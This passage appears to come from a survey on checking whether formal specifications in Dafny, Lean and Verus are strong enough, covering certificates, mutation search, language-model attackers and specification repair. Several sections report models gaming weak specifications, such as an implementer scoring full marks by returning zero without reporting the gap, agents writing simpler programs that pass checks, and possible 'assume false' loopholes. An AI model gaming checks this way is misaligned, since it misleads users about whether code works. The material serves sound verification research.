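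In general, with P as the precondition and Q as the postcondition, the verifier has to prove the following for all inputs x₁ and x₂ that satisfy P, and for all outputs y₁ and y₂:

x₁ = x₂ ∧ Q(x₁, y₁) ∧ Q(x₂, y₂) ⇒ y₁ = y₂

The ladder specification fails this test. Its postcondition is y ≥ 0, so y₁ = 462 and y₂ = 0 satisfy everything to the left of the arrow but violate the right side. The harness has two copies of the input because some methods modify their inputs, and changes made by the first call must not affect the second. Using two real calls also avoids the problem with the array of squares, since Dafny treats an array returned by the first call as having existed before the second.

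The formula also holds for a specification that no program can meet, and for one whose precondition no input satisfies. DafnyCert rules out the first case by requiring the original program to verify. To check for the second, it adds `assert false` at the end of the harness and rejects the certificate if Dafny can prove it, since the harness's assumptions then contradict each other. Dafny might fail to detect a contradiction, so a strength certificate still depends on the assumption that some input satisfies the precondition.

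The harness sometimes needs proof hints. One method in the dataset adds each element of a sequence to the next, and its specification fixes both the length and every element of the result. Dafny can prove that the two results have equal lengths and equal elements, but it needs a few lines of hints to conclude that the sequences are equal. The five-clause sorting specification is likely to need hints too, because proving that two sorted lists with equal counts are identical requires induction.

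### Looking for a second program

When the harness doesn't verify, DafnyCert looks for a program that meets the same specification and behaves differently:

1. It translates the original method into Python, generates up to 200 inputs that satisfy the precondition, and records the method's outputs.
2. MutDafny produces mutants, and the verifier checks each one against the unchanged specification.
3. DafnyCert runs every survivor on the saved inputs and compares its outputs with the recorded ones.
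4. At the first difference, it writes a certificate containing the original, the mutant and the separating input, and Dafny checks the whole file again. If the file passes, the search stops.

Step 3 deals with the problem that took up most of the eight hours in the earlier study. An equivalent mutant never produces a different output, so it never gets into a certificate and nobody has to read it.

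For the ladder method, this search produced the mutant `result := 0` and the single-rung ladder on which it returns 0 instead of 462.

Even that small input is hard to find by chance, because the precondition requires the rungs to be positive and strictly increasing. Five different non-zero integers drawn at random, with either sign equally likely, meet this condition about once in 3,840 tries. DafnyCert therefore recognises common kinds of precondition and builds suitable inputs directly, for example by sorting a list of positive numbers. It found at least one allowed input for 96.4% of the methods with this guidance and 87.8% without it.

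The original 40 operators only make local changes. To find what was missing, two of the researchers examined methods for which no mutant had survived, worked out what each specification left unconstrained, and wrote nine new operators. One swaps the first two elements of a list, another adds 1 to an arithmetic expression, and a third replaces the whole method body with default outputs such as zero or an empty list.

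Running all 49 operators is slow. They produced 112,734 mutants on a sample of 491 methods, about 230 per method. Silva and colleagues looked for the subset that produces the fewest mutants while still succeeding on a chosen share of the methods where the full set succeeded. Formally, they minimise the sum of C_o·z_o under that constraint, where C_o is the number of mutants that operator o produces and z_o is 1 if they keep the operator and 0 if they drop it. The table shows what different subsets achieve on the 431 methods in the sample that have weak specifications.

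| Operators kept | Weak specifications exposed | Share of all mutants |
|---|---|---|
| default outputs only | 68.7% | 0.6% |
| default outputs and swapping two elements | 77.0% | 1.0% |
| default outputs and one original operator | 84.5% | 1.4% |
| 8 operators | 89.1% | 4.5% |
| 9 operators | 92.8% | 11.8% |
| 12 operators | 93.7% | 22.7% |

The first row is the most useful result for anyone planning an attack. A program that returns default values exposes more than two thirds of the weak specifications, and trying this requires roughly one or two mutants per method. Trivial postconditions were rare in *Re:Form*, but a nontrivial postcondition can still accept a trivial program, as with the ladder. Language models wrote the specifications in this sample, so the exact percentage may not hold for other code.

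Going from 84.5% to 93.7% takes about sixteen times as many mutants. The 12 operators in the last row exposed everything that all 49 did, and they also exposed 91.6% of the 2,841 weak specifications in the rest of VeriEquivBench. With a limit of 300 seconds per method, the smaller set had slightly more successes than the full one (402 against 381) because the full set often ran out of time before it reached a useful mutant.

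### Trusting the certificate instead of the tool

A bug in DafnyCert could produce a certificate that proves nothing, so a separate program, the validator, checks every certificate regardless of its source. It regenerates the template from the original benchmark file and compares it with the certificate byte by byte, allowing differences only in a few marked regions. In those regions, it rejects `assume` statements and anything else that Dafny would accept without proof.

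Dafny then has to verify the file. For a certificate of strength, Dafny verifies the original program and the harness, and the `assert false` check described above follows. For a certificate of weakness, Dafny verifies the original program and the mutant. The validator also checks that the two programs receive the same input in separate memory. Finally, it runs them, checks that the input satisfies the precondition, and confirms that the outputs differ.

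A user who accepts a certificate therefore has to trust the validator and Dafny, including Dafny's compiler if the certificate is one of weakness, but not the certificate's creator. This matters most when the creator is a language model, which might try a loophole such as `assume false`.

### Yield and running time

Silva and colleagues applied DafnyCert to 3,910 methods from VeriEquivBench and DafnySynthesis. They eventually obtained a certificate for every method, showing that 3,323 specifications were weak and 587 were strong. DafnyCert produced 3,055 of the weakness certificates (91.9%) and 515 of the strength certificates (87.7%) without help. The benchmarks' own labels differ from the certificates for about one method in six.

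The complete run took 58.0 hours of computing, or about 4.8 hours on a workstation handling 12 methods at a time. The 515 proofs of strength took 0.3 hours, with a median of 2.6 seconds. The 3,055 successful searches took 42.1 hours, with a median of 35 seconds, mostly spent verifying mutants. The 340 methods for which DafnyCert found no certificate of either kind took the other 15.6 hours. It makes sense to try the proof first because it takes so little time.

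### The 340 methods left over

Of the 340, 268 had weak specifications. The search had failed on them for several reasons:

| What went wrong | Methods |
|---|---|
| the input generator failed | 9 |
| MutDafny made no mutants | 7 |
| the search found no allowed input | 107 |
| outputs never differed, on fewer than 50 inputs | 49 |
| outputs never differed, on 50 or more inputs | 96 |

In 165 of these cases, the search had few inputs or none. A mutant can verify and still behave differently from the original, but DafnyCert cannot show this without a suitable input. For the 96 methods with plenty of inputs, the mutants may all have been equivalent, or their outputs may differ only on inputs that were not tried. The researchers suggest aiming inputs at the branch that a mutation affects, and building mutants from outputs that the specification is known to allow.

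The other 72 specifications were strong, but Dafny couldn't verify the harness. It usually stopped within seconds, so more time wouldn't have helped. The missing proofs had a median length of 32 lines, and 59 of the 72 needed a lemma proved by induction.

Silva and colleagues completed four of the 340 certificates by hand and wrote their strategies into a prompt. They then gave the remaining 336 methods to a Claude Code agent running Claude Sonnet 5. For each method, the agent had to supply either the missing proof or a second program with a separating input, and it could run the validator and correct its mistakes. The validator accepted certificates for all 336 methods, 279 of them on the first attempt. The work took about 6.8 hours and cost $90.09, or $0.27 per method.

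The researchers estimate that using the agent for all 3,910 methods would have cost about $1,048 and taken 79 hours. Running the mutation tool first and using a model only on the methods it leaves unresolved is much cheaper. Still, for nearly every weak specification where the mutation search had failed, a general-purpose agent found a second program, taking little more than a minute per method on average.

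### What a failed search shows

If only the search for a second program were run on this dataset, it would find nothing for 855 specifications. These are the 268 weak ones it missed and all 587 strong ones, since no valid certificate of weakness exists for a strong specification. So 31% of the specifications for which the search found nothing would still be weak.

That is a large improvement on the 85% that were weak to begin with, but how reassuring it is depends on the starting point. If w is the share of weak specifications before the search and s is the share of those that the search exposes, then

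P(weak | nothing found) = w(1 − s) / (w(1 − s) + 1 − w)

With w = 0.85 and s = 0.919, this gives the 31% above. If only half the specifications had been weak at the start, the figure would be 7.5% for the same search. An author seldom knows w or s, and s varies from one specification to another. For the 107 methods where the search found no allowed input, it never compared two outputs, so its failure is not evidence that those specifications are strong. A report of a failed search should at least state how many inputs and how many surviving mutants the search compared.

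DafnyCert uses the mutation score as a fallback to fill this gap. A specification that rejects every mutant seems stronger than one that accepts some, so DafnyCert classifies a specification as weak if any mutant survives and as strong otherwise. The certificates made it possible to check how well this works on 324 of the 340 leftover methods. The other 16 had no mutation score.

| | Actually weak | Actually strong |
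|---|---|---|
| at least one mutant survived | 231 | 61 |
| no mutant survived | 21 | 11 |

Of the 32 specifications with a perfect score, 21 (66%) were weak. In the whole group, 78% were weak, so specifications with a perfect score were only slightly less likely to be weak. Equivalent mutants caused the opposite error, making 61 of the 72 strong specifications look weak. The correlation between the classification and the truth was 0.0968, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

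Allowing some mutants to survive, and classifying a specification as weak only when it scores below 83%, raises the correlation to 0.6955. Silva and colleagues could find that threshold only because they already had the certificates, and a different collection might need another one. These 324 methods are also the hard cases that remained after the easier proofs and searches had succeeded, so the score may be more informative on specifications in general.

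Other indirect measures have similar problems. *ProofPulse* (2026) measures how much of a program the verifier needs to prove the postcondition, on the theory that unused lines indicate something the specification leaves out. But proving a weak specification can require every line. Suppose a program for the absolute value returns x if x is at least 0 and −x otherwise, and the postcondition requires only that the result isn't negative. The proof uses both branches, yet a program that always returns 7 would also verify. On the dataset of certified methods, the tool's classifications had a correlation of 0.4881 with the true labels. Treating every specification as weak unless VeriEquivBench's check proved it strong gave a correlation of 0.6569.

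Altering the expected outputs, as Lahiri did, has a similar limit. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026) randomly alters expected outputs in Lean, assuming that each input has a single intended output. A postcondition that rejects every altered output may still accept wrong outputs that the search did not generate.

Agreement between several independent programs is even weaker evidence, because good programmers often choose the same conventional solution whether or not a specification requires it. *Measuring What a Specification Determines* (2026) tested for this with a control group that worked without the specification. In the paper's material, implementers agreed on every decision the specification settled even without it, so their agreement couldn't show that the specification had any effect.

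If Dafny is sound and some input satisfies the precondition, a verified harness proves that the specification permits at most one output for each allowed input. The proof doesn't depend on which mutants or inputs somebody tried, and it makes further searching unnecessary. Of the 3,910 specifications, 587 now have such a proof.

### Strong specifications of the wrong thing

All of this applies only to deterministic methods. The 3,910 methods are also short, self-contained benchmark problems, and the researchers had left out 2,612 others because Dafny couldn't verify them. Industrial programs share more memory and have more complicated module structures, which will make harnesses and inputs harder to build.

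A certificate of weakness proves that two outputs are possible, not that either of them is wrong.

A certificate of strength has a more serious limitation, because it compares the specification with a program and never with the request that led to it. *SpecRL* (2026), a study of models trained to write specifications, notes that its own measure can't recover an intention that the code doesn't contain. On *VeriEquivBench*, GPT-5 passed the equivalence check for 2.65% of a set of new problems, more than the two other commercial models in the comparison. Many of the answers that passed were simplified programs that didn't do what the user had asked. One published example is a program for counting tournament brackets that returns 2 to the power of the number of players minus one. The postcondition requires exactly this value, so the specification is strong, but the program doesn't satisfy the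 request.

To catch such mistakes, VeriEquivBench adds another step in which a model translates the specification back into English so the user can compare it with the original request. In the experiments, Claude 4 made this comparison in place of a user.

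## Language-model attackers put to the test, 2026

Mutation search needs a correct program to start from, and it doesn't use the request that the specification is supposed to express. A language model can compare the request with the specification and write a wrong program from scratch. Aggarwal and colleagues used such an attacker in 2024 to discard specifications, but they didn't measure how often it missed a gap. In 2026 several groups gave their attackers an oracle, and one researcher compared ways of running the attack.

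### Turning wrong programs into tests

Bai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VeriScale*, used an attacker to improve Verina, a benchmark of 189 programming tasks in Lean. Verina uses examples to test whether a model's specification accepts correct outputs and rejects wrong outputs and forbidden inputs. The original benchmark had only about 13 wrong outputs per task, and even a weak specification can easily reject an arbitrary wrong output. For example, if a sorting specification ignores duplicates, testing it on the unsorted list [9, 2, 5] won't reveal the problem.

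Bai and colleagues produced more revealing wrong outputs in four steps:

1. Six models write specifications for the tasks.
2. A stronger model, GPT-5.3-Codex, reads the task and one of these specifications, and writes five programs that should satisfy the specification and still get the task wrong.
3. The programs run on inputs that the task allows.
4. An output becomes a negative test if it differs from the reference program's output and the specification accepts it.

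The attacker's prompt suggests mostly degenerate implementations, such as returning a constant or returning the input unchanged. It forbids `sorry`, new axioms and redefinitions of equality, so the attacker has to find a gap in the specification. It also states that a program that solves the task correctly counts as a failure.

The published attacks on insertion sort include programs that return an empty list, the input unchanged, the input reversed, a list of zeros, or the first element repeated. The reversing program gives the correct answer on [0, −1, −2, −3, −4] because that list is in descending order, but six other wrong programs fail on it. Bai and colleagues also used the attacker's programs to choose inputs for a smaller version of the benchmark, keeping the inputs that exposed the most wrong programs.

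When the attacker couldn't produce a wrong program, the fallback was to drop constraints from the benchmark's own correct specification until the attacker had something to exploit. The resulting tests cover mistakes a model might make later, but they aren't evidence that any of the six models had made them. The paper doesn't report how often the attacker succeeded or how often it needed the fallback.

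With the enlarged tests, GPT-5.5's score for writing specifications fell from 68.78% to 44.44%, or from 130 tasks to 84. Its score for writing programs fell less, from 96.83% to 86.24%. GPT-5.5 was not among the six models whose specifications the attacker had studied, so the tests were useful beyond those six.

The whole fall can't be attributed to the attacker, though. Bai and colleagues also used about 63 times as many correct examples and about 183 times as many forbidden inputs, and a specification has to pass every kind of example to score. Some specifications may have failed because they rejected a correct output, and the paper doesn't separate these cases.

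### Acceptance on particular outputs

Bai and colleagues check only whether the specification accepts the outputs that a wrong program produced, so a program that passes on three inputs might violate the postcondition on a fourth. Lean could in principle prove that one of these wrong programs meets a specification on every allowed input, but they don't require such a proof.

As with Lahiri's altered outputs, one wrong output that the specification accepts is enough to reveal a weakness in it, even if the attacker's own program would fail verification.

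This shortcut spares the attacker from writing Lean proofs, which probably helps explain why the model calls for the whole expansion cost only $58.89, or about 31 cents per task. The shortcut also reduces accuracy, because any output that differs from the reference output counts as wrong. If a task has several right answers, one of them can become a negative test, and a good specification then loses its point for accepting it.

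Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *VeriContest*, also tested postconditions on wrong outputs, but without aiming their wrong programs at a particular gap. Their benchmark has 1,006 competitive-programming problems in Verus. For each problem, a model wrote five plausible but faulty programs, and the researchers kept only those that passed some tests and failed others. They added mutants from an ordinary mutation tool and, where they still needed more wrong outputs, altered correct ones directly.

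They then translated 85% of the postconditions into Rust code that they could run on these outputs, and reviewed the rest by hand. This exposed 60 incomplete postconditions in specifications that people had already reviewed. One was for the problem of finding the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or returning −1 for both if the number is missing. The specification did not require each position to be either −1 or non-negative, so it accepted [−9, −8].

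In *AuXSpec* (2026), the attacker must name a flaw in the specification before it writes anything. A postcondition for a maximum, for instance, might require the answer to be achievable without requiring that no larger value is. The attacker then writes a wrong answer that the flaw would let through. The instructions treat a wrong answer that doesn't exploit such a flaw as worthless. This search is more deliberate than that of Lahiri's tool, which added a random number to the expected output.

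*AuXSpec* has a separate attacker for preconditions. If n should lie between 1 and 8, the attacker proposes 9, which any precondition that is missing the upper limit will accept. Wrong programs aren't much help in finding this kind of mistake, because a precondition that allows too many inputs makes verification harder. In *Verus-SpecGym*, two models specifying a problem about n rectangles both left out the guarantee that at least n − 1 of them share a point. Without it, nobody could prove the correct program correct, so the mistake would block honest implementers as well as attackers.

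### Twelve specifications with a missing postcondition

Bai and colleagues removed constraints only when an attack failed. Agrawal (2026), in *When Correctness Feedback Erases Evidence*, deliberately removed or relaxed one postcondition for each of the 12 functions in an experiment, so that the missing requirement was known in advance. The functions came from the benchmark by Xie and colleagues. The change left the output unconstrained for seven functions and kept a weaker requirement for the other five.

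In one of those five problems, the program must find the next year after a given one in which all four digits are different. Agrawal removed the requirement that the answer be the earliest such year. One attack then returned 9876 for every input, including the official test input 1987, for which the right answer is 2013. The program passed verification because the digits of 9876 all differ and it is later than any year the problem allows as input.

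An attack counted as a success only if the program met four conditions:

- It verifies against the weakened specification.
- It no longer verifies once the missing postcondition is back.
- It compiles and runs.
- It gives a wrong answer on at least one official test case.

The last condition is important because a failed proof alone doesn't show that a program is wrong, whereas the test case gives an input and output that anyone can check.

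Agrawal ran the experiment with Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V3.2, Devstral 2 and Qwen3-Coder-480B. Each of the four models attacked each of the 12 functions in three separate episodes, for a total of 144 episodes per method. In every episode the model had three calls, and the software selected the most promising of the three programs for the final check. The methods differed in what the model received in its second and third calls.

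| Second and third calls | Successful episodes, out of 144 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Start afresh, with no feedback | 85 | 59.0% |
| Revise the previous program, with dummy feedback | 71 | 49.3% |
| Revise it, with compiler, verifier and test results | 39 | 27.1% |
| Revise it after the model assesses it | 34 | 23.6% |

The dummy feedback had the same layout as the real feedback, but every result read "not evaluated". This separates the effect of repeatedly revising one program from the effect of seeing real results. An attacker that keeps revising one program might get stuck on a poor idea whatever feedback it receives, which would account for the difference between 85 and 71. The larger difference, between 71 and 39, comes from replacing the dummy results with real ones.

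All four models did better without feedback, by 31 to 36 percentage points, and results were better without feedback on 11 of the 12 tasks. If neither method were better, a split at least that uneven across the tasks would occur by chance about 0.6% of the time.

Malformed answers explain a small part of the gap. At least one call failed to parse in 49 of the episodes with real feedback, compared with 15 of the independent ones. Agrawal wrote a program that closed brackets and removed surrounding text, then reran the checks. The totals rose to 52 and 91, so most of the difference remained.

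### Why useful feedback can spoil an attack

Suppose an implementer writes a program that always returns 9876. The feedback shows that the program verifies but fails the test for 1987, where the expected answer is 2013. The implementer should now work out how to find the earliest suitable year. An attacker with the same feedback should stop, because it was looking for a program that verifies and fails a test.

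Agrawal's prompt told the model to find a program that the specification allows but the task rejects, and suggested preserving a failure on the tests. But the same prompt listed tests under "Pass" and "Fail", and models are trained extensively to turn failures into passes. Revising a program to fix its failures leads towards the correct program, which is useless as an attack.

That explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it directly. The feedback combined compiler errors, verifier errors and test results. The compiler and verifier errors should help an attacker whose program doesn't verify yet, and only the test results could lead it to repair a successful attack. Agrawal never supplied one kind of feedback without the others, so the effect of each is unknown. The explanation also fits poorly with the result for the self-assessment method, which did worst of all even though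 it supplied no test results.

In this experiment, the feedback seems to have wasted the later calls. The paper's title suggests that feedback erases evidence, meaning that the attacker corrects a wrong program it has already found. But the software could select a program from any of the three calls, so a success on the first call should have survived the later ones.

The first call used the same prompt in both methods. Counting only the first of the independent calls gives 38 successes, and the other two raised the total to 85. Three independent draws with that success rate would succeed about 60% of the time:

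1 − (1 − 38/144)³ ≈ 0.601

The feedback method finished with 39 successes. If its first calls did about as well as the independent ones, two rounds of feedback added almost nothing. But feedback didn't turn every attack into a solution. In 28 of the successes, the selected program came from the third call.

Other evidence suggests that feedback can help when it reports whether the attack worked. When Silva and colleagues used a Claude Code agent on Dafny specifications, it completed 57 of its 336 certificates only after the validator had rejected an earlier attempt. The validator's messages directly concerned the agent's task, which was to produce either a second program or a proof that none exists.

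A practical setup could let the attacker use the compiler and verifier until a program verifies, then run the tests without showing it the results, and stop if a test fails. Nobody has compared this setup with independent attempts. Until someone does, Agrawal's result is a good reason to keep test results out of the attacker's prompt, but a weaker reason to withhold verifier errors.

### How far the success rates carry

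Independent attempts succeeded in only 50 of 84 episodes on the seven functions with no remaining requirement on the output, and in only 2 of 12 on one of them. These functions should have been trivial because, as Agrawal acknowledges, constants such as 0 or `true` can satisfy such a specification. A short script that tried a few constants would probably have done better. The failures must therefore depend a good deal on the prompts, the answer format and the checking software, as well as on the models' ability to find a gap.

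Constants were enough even for at least two of the five harder functions, the one about years and a maximisation problem for which always returning 0 succeeded. The attacker also had to answer with a single Rust expression and couldn't write loops, so it never had to find a loop invariant for a complicated wrong program such as the padded sort.

The prompt also made the search easier by telling the model that somebody had deliberately weakened the specification and by including eight examples of wrong programs. An attacker of an ordinary specification has neither advantage. It doesn't know whether the specification has a gap, and nobody can restore a missing postcondition to confirm the result. Since every specification in the experiment had a gap, the results can't show how an attacker behaves when the specification is complete.

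For these reasons, the 59% figure does not estimate how often a model would find a natural gap. Natural gaps might be harder to find than a missing postcondition that the prompt mentions. Some might be easier than the functions where the answer format hindered the model.

The effect of feedback may be specific to this setting too. In the Dafny experiments, most models scored close to perfect without feedback. Only Qwen had room to improve, and it succeeded 23 times out of 24 with feedback, compared with 21 without. In Lean, the feedback method solved 14 of 48 cases and independent attempts solved 12. A rerun of the independent attempts solved 8, so differences of this size could easily be chance.

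Agrawal reran the independent method in Verus as well, two days later, and again counted 85 successes, though not all in the same episodes. Of the 59 episodes that had failed the first time, 11 succeeded on the second run. Another run of the same attacker can therefore succeed even after three calls have found nothing.

This is a workshop paper by one researcher, and a replication would be valuable. A preliminary extension to eight more Verus tasks gave a similar gap, with 49 successes in 96 episodes for independent attempts and 21 for the feedback method. (Agrawal also used the wrong programs to repair the specifications, which is a separate experiment.)

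### Attacks on specifications that nobody weakened

*SWE-Proof* gives a better idea of what attackers find in serious attempts at a specification. Its tasks are real issues from software repositories. One group of agents writes the specification after seeing the official fix, and separate agents then attack the specification without seeing that fix.

The attacker that tests the specification's strength has to produce a program that passes verification but that anyone who had read the issue could see was wrong. The attacker's claim of success counts only if the verifier accepts the program. If an attack works, the specification goes back to the construction agents, and the wrong program joins a permanent collection of tests.

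This attacker examined 3,002 specifications in their final form, drawn from 766 issues with up to four specification languages per issue, and found two that allowed a wrong program. The construction process had already used earlier successful attacks to revise the specifications, so the remaining rate is, as the paper says, close to zero by construction. It can't serve as an estimate of how often unrevised specifications have gaps.

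The more informative test used specifications that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote from the issue and the repository alone. Three auditors examined each specification and ran candidate implementations through the verifier. The study covered 500 issues with each of three verification tools: Nagini for typed Python, Velvet for a small imperative language inside Lean, and Lean itself.

| Fault in the specification | Nagini | Velvet | Lean |
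|---|---|---|---|
| A buggy implementation of the specified functions can verify | 5.6% | 2.8% | 3.4% |
| The specification leaves out part of the behaviour the issue requires | 52.2% | 38.0% | 37.2% |

Suppose an issue requires changes to two functions but the specification describes only one. Even if it describes that function perfectly, a program that fixes that function and leaves the other broken still verifies, and the issue remains unresolved. An attacker who concentrates on the specified function will miss this program.

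A requirement missing from the specification is hard to find by working from the specification alone. The attacker has to start with the issue, list what must change, and check each item against the specification. *SWE-Proof* gives this job to a separate attacker, which describes a concrete situation where the specification and the issue disagree. Confirming such a finding takes more judgement than confirming a wrong program, because the verifier can check that a program passes but can't interpret an issue.

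All the auditors are language models, and a specification passes if two of the three accept it. Two auditors who found nothing could therefore outvote one with a working exploit, so the first row of the table may be too low. The repository's hidden tests provide some independent support for the overall verdicts. When Claude also wrote a patch for the issue, the auditors rejected its specification in 92.3% of the cases where the patch failed those tests and in 50.5% of the cases where it passed. The auditors hadn't seen the patch or the test results.

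Running the accumulated test programs took 87.0 hours of verifier time, compared with 8.4 hours for the released specifications themselves. One wrong program took 46 minutes to reject. But when a specification changes, its author can rerun every old attack without generating new ones.

### Independent of whom?

An attacker can be independent of the specification's author, of the implementer, or of corrective feedback. Only independence from corrective feedback has had a controlled test, in Agrawal's experiment. There are good reasons and sensible designs for the other two kinds of independence, but no study has run the same attacker with and without them.

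An attacker independent of the specification's author should help because an author who forgot a requirement is likely to forget it again when thinking of wrong programs. Bugrara's thirty-two faulty wallets had this problem. *SWE-Proof* similarly uses separate attackers on the grounds that an agent that has already interpreted an issue is a poor judge of its own interpretation.

Using a different model for the attack doesn't guarantee this independence. In Bai and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.3-Codex attacked specifications that other models had written, but those models had worked from structured task summaries that GPT-5.3-Codex prepared. If a summary omitted a requirement, the attacker might well overlook the same requirement, although it also received the original task description. Conversely, two calls to one model can produce different interpretations. Maji's two readers, both GPT-4.1-mini,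 disagreed on about 40% of the clinical trial documents.

Independence from the implementer has a different purpose. Someone who reads a program before deciding what it should do may take its mistakes for intentions. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) found this when models were shown a faulty implementation while writing specifications. Among the specifications that let the faulty program pass, more reproduced its mistake than were simply too weak. An attacker who sees the implementation might likewise treat its wrong outputs as correct, but this is a guess, because the experiment tested models that were writing specifications.

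The implementer can sometimes be the attacker, intentionally or not. Tan's model found the gap in the Cowbell Packing specification because a program that returned zero earned full marks. The model had no incentive to report the gap, and somebody had to read the program to notice it.

*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that asks agents to write and verify whole repositories in Lean. It gives agents a reason to report a specification they believe is impossible to satisfy, by letting them submit a proof that it is. They may also prove that the reference code is wrong. During development, these proofs exposed several errors that manual review had missed.

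Implementers have a reason to report an impossible specification, because it blocks their work, but they have less reason to report a weak one, because it makes their work easier. Ye and colleagues found that agents sometimes avoided a difficult algorithm by writing a simpler program that met the same specifications. This is legitimate if the simpler program does what the user wanted, but their audit has no procedure for reporting when it doesn't.

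## Repairing a specification from the wrong program it allowed

A successful attack produces a program that verifies and an input on which its output looks wrong. Before changing anything, the specification's author has to decide whether the output really is wrong. Let I(x) be the set of outputs the author would accept for an input x, and let A_S(x), as before, be the set the specification permits. The program is wrong only if it returns an output in A_S(x) that is not in I(x).

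### Freedom that the author wants

Suppose somebody asks for the largest element of a list, but the postcondition requires only that the result be in the list. As *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* (2026) points out, a program that returns the smallest element satisfies this postcondition. The request has only one right answer, so the program is wrong and the specification needs repair.

If a route planner is asked for a shortest path and two paths tie, an attacker's program that returns the other one is still correct. Adding a clause to break the tie would only reject good implementations.

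Safety properties leave even more behavior unspecified. A specification for the traffic lights at a crossing might require only that the two roads never have a green light at the same time. A program that keeps every light red forever satisfies it. The specification would be inadequate for the whole controller, but its author may have wanted only to rule out collisions. In that case, the program shows that the requirement for traffic to eventually move must be stated elsewhere.

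An author can always say after an attack that the specification was loose on purpose, and IronFleet's developers said something close to that about repeated requests. The best reply is to ask the author to confirm the freedom in writing, since a reader can't tell whether it was intended or a clause was forgotten. The freedom also makes extra work for anyone who relies on the specification, because they have to handle every output it permits. For example, the C standard leaves some evaluation orders unspecified, within limits, and *The Right Kind of Non-Determinism* (2022) describes a way to verify C programs against every order the standard allows.

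For the route planner, the author could add a comment and a stored check that the specification accepts both paths. The two-call harness still helps if it compares the paths' lengths rather than the paths themselves. If the harness verifies, the specification never accepts a longer path.

Whether an answer is wrong sometimes depends on the wording of the request. *Verus-SpecGym* includes a specification for finding 20 in the sorted list [10, 20, 20, 20, 30] that accepts any position holding a 20, such as position 3 (counting from zero). Position 3 would be correct if the request were for any occurrence, but it is wrong because the request was for the leftmost one, which is at position 1.

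An automatic oracle should therefore compare an output with all the acceptable answers when possible. *Mutation Testing with Hyperproperties* (2019) makes a related distinction for models that can behave in more than one way. If a drinks machine may serve either coffee or tea, a mutant that serves nothing differs from both permitted outputs, so a test can definitely expose it. A mutant that always serves tea differs only from the coffee output, and that difference is not evidence of a fault.

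*TestSuiteBench* (2026), which evaluates test suites that coding agents write from specifications, labels surviving mutants by cause. The written specification may be silent or ambiguous about the behaviour, it may contradict the reference program, or it may be clear, in which case the tests are weak. The same questions work for a formal specification if they are asked of the original request. If the request doesn't cover the behaviour, the specification's author has to decide what it should be. If the request contradicts the reference program, one of the two needs correcting. If the request is clear and the wrong program violates it, the formal specification is at fault.

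### The repair loop

One of the weak specifications that Amaral and colleagues found, for listing the elements of one array that are missing from another, admits a program that always returns an empty list. The repair adds the second clause below:

```
ensures forall v :: v in r ==> v in a && v !in b
ensures forall v :: v in a && v !in b ==> v in r   // added
```

The specification writer should first save the wrong program with an input on which it fails, such as a = [1,2,3] and b = [2], where the right answer is [1,3] but the program returns []. After adding a clause to rule out the program, the writer runs the verifier on the saved program, which should now fail, and on the intended implementation, which should still pass.

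The verifier may at first reject the intended implementation, even though it is correct, because its loop invariant is too weak. The invariant probably states only that everything in r belongs there, which was all the old specification required. To prove the new clause, the verifier also needs an invariant that every suitable element examined so far is already in r. It helps to check separately that the specification accepts [1,3] on the saved input.

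The attacker then tries the new specification, which still permits [3,1] and [1,1,3], so the author has to decide whether order and repetition matter. If any order is acceptable but repetition isn't, the next repair only needs to rule out repetition. The loop can stop when the author would accept every program the specification still allows. When there is only one right answer, the author can confirm this by proving that the specification allows only one. Otherwise, the author may have no better evidence than a series of failed attacks.

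The edits a model can make when repairing a specification should be limited, because the easiest way to make a failing test pass is often to delete the clause that fails. *AuXSpec* lets the model change only the faulty block in each round and freezes everything already accepted. Only 34.8% of its problems passed every stage at the first attempt, but repair recovered most of the others within two of the 18 rounds allowed.

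*AuXSpec* has two versions of each postcondition, one for proofs and one that Lean can run on test cases. Attempts to prove that the two versions agreed exposed errors in 31 of 3,037 problems that had passed both the tests and the model judges. In 19 of the 31, the mistake was in the version for proofs, which the tests never run. An author who repairs an executable copy of a clause should also check the version that the verifier uses.

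### What changes and what stays fixed

This loop resembles counterexample-guided synthesis, an older method in which a synthesiser proposes a program and a verifier looks for an input on which the program breaks the specification. The synthesiser adds that input to its list and proposes a program that handles it, while the specification stays the same. *Automated Repair of OpenID Connect Programs (Extended Version)* (2025) applies the idea to login software. If a patch violates a formal model of the login protocol, the next prompt contains the patch, the relevant part of the model and the steps that led to the violation.

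Similar loops can change other things:

| Method | Stays fixed | Changes | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterexample-guided synthesis | specification | program | an input on which the program breaks the specification |
| *ExVerus* (2026) | program and specification | proof | a program state on which a step of the proof fails |
| *Weakening Goals in Logical Specifications* (2025) | system | property, made weaker | behaviour that the system has and the property forbids |
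| Specification repair | intended behaviour | specification, usually made stronger | a wrong program that the specification accepts |

In counterexample-guided synthesis, the verifier supplies counterexamples until it proves that the program satisfies the specification, and then the search stops. In specification repair, the verifier has already accepted the wrong program, so a different oracle has to identify the program as wrong and determine when to stop the repair.

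The weakening method treats the existing system as correct and loosens the property until the system satisfies it. This is useful for finding out what a system guarantees, but if the system has a bug, the final property will allow the bug. An author who adjusts a specification until the current program verifies runs the same risk.

### Clauses that exclude too little or too much

A repair can exclude little more than the program the attacker found. In Agrawal's task of finding the next year with four different digits, the clause `result != 9876` rules out the program that always returns 9876, but the attacker can switch to 9875. Adding the failed test as a clause is no better, because a program can return the required 2013 for the input 1987 and 9876 for every other input.

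The specification is missing the requirement that every year strictly between the input year y and the result r have a repeated digit. Together with the requirements that r be later than y and have four different digits, this leaves exactly one answer for each input. FitSpec's users similarly found that a clause aimed at one mutant left hundreds of others alive.

A repair can also exclude correct programs. In the array example, somebody might notice that the right answer to the saved input has two elements, and require the length of r to be the length of a minus the length of b. This clause rejects the empty list and accepts [1,3]. But if a is [1,2,3] and b is [7], a correct program returns [1,2,3], and the clause rejects it because it requires a list of two elements.

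Verifying the intended implementation again would catch that mistake, but not a clause that describes the implementation too closely. If a route planner always returns the alphabetically first of several shortest paths, it will satisfy a clause requiring that path, but the clause will reject every planner that returns a different shortest path. So when a task has several right answers, the author should check that the repaired specification accepts more than one of them.

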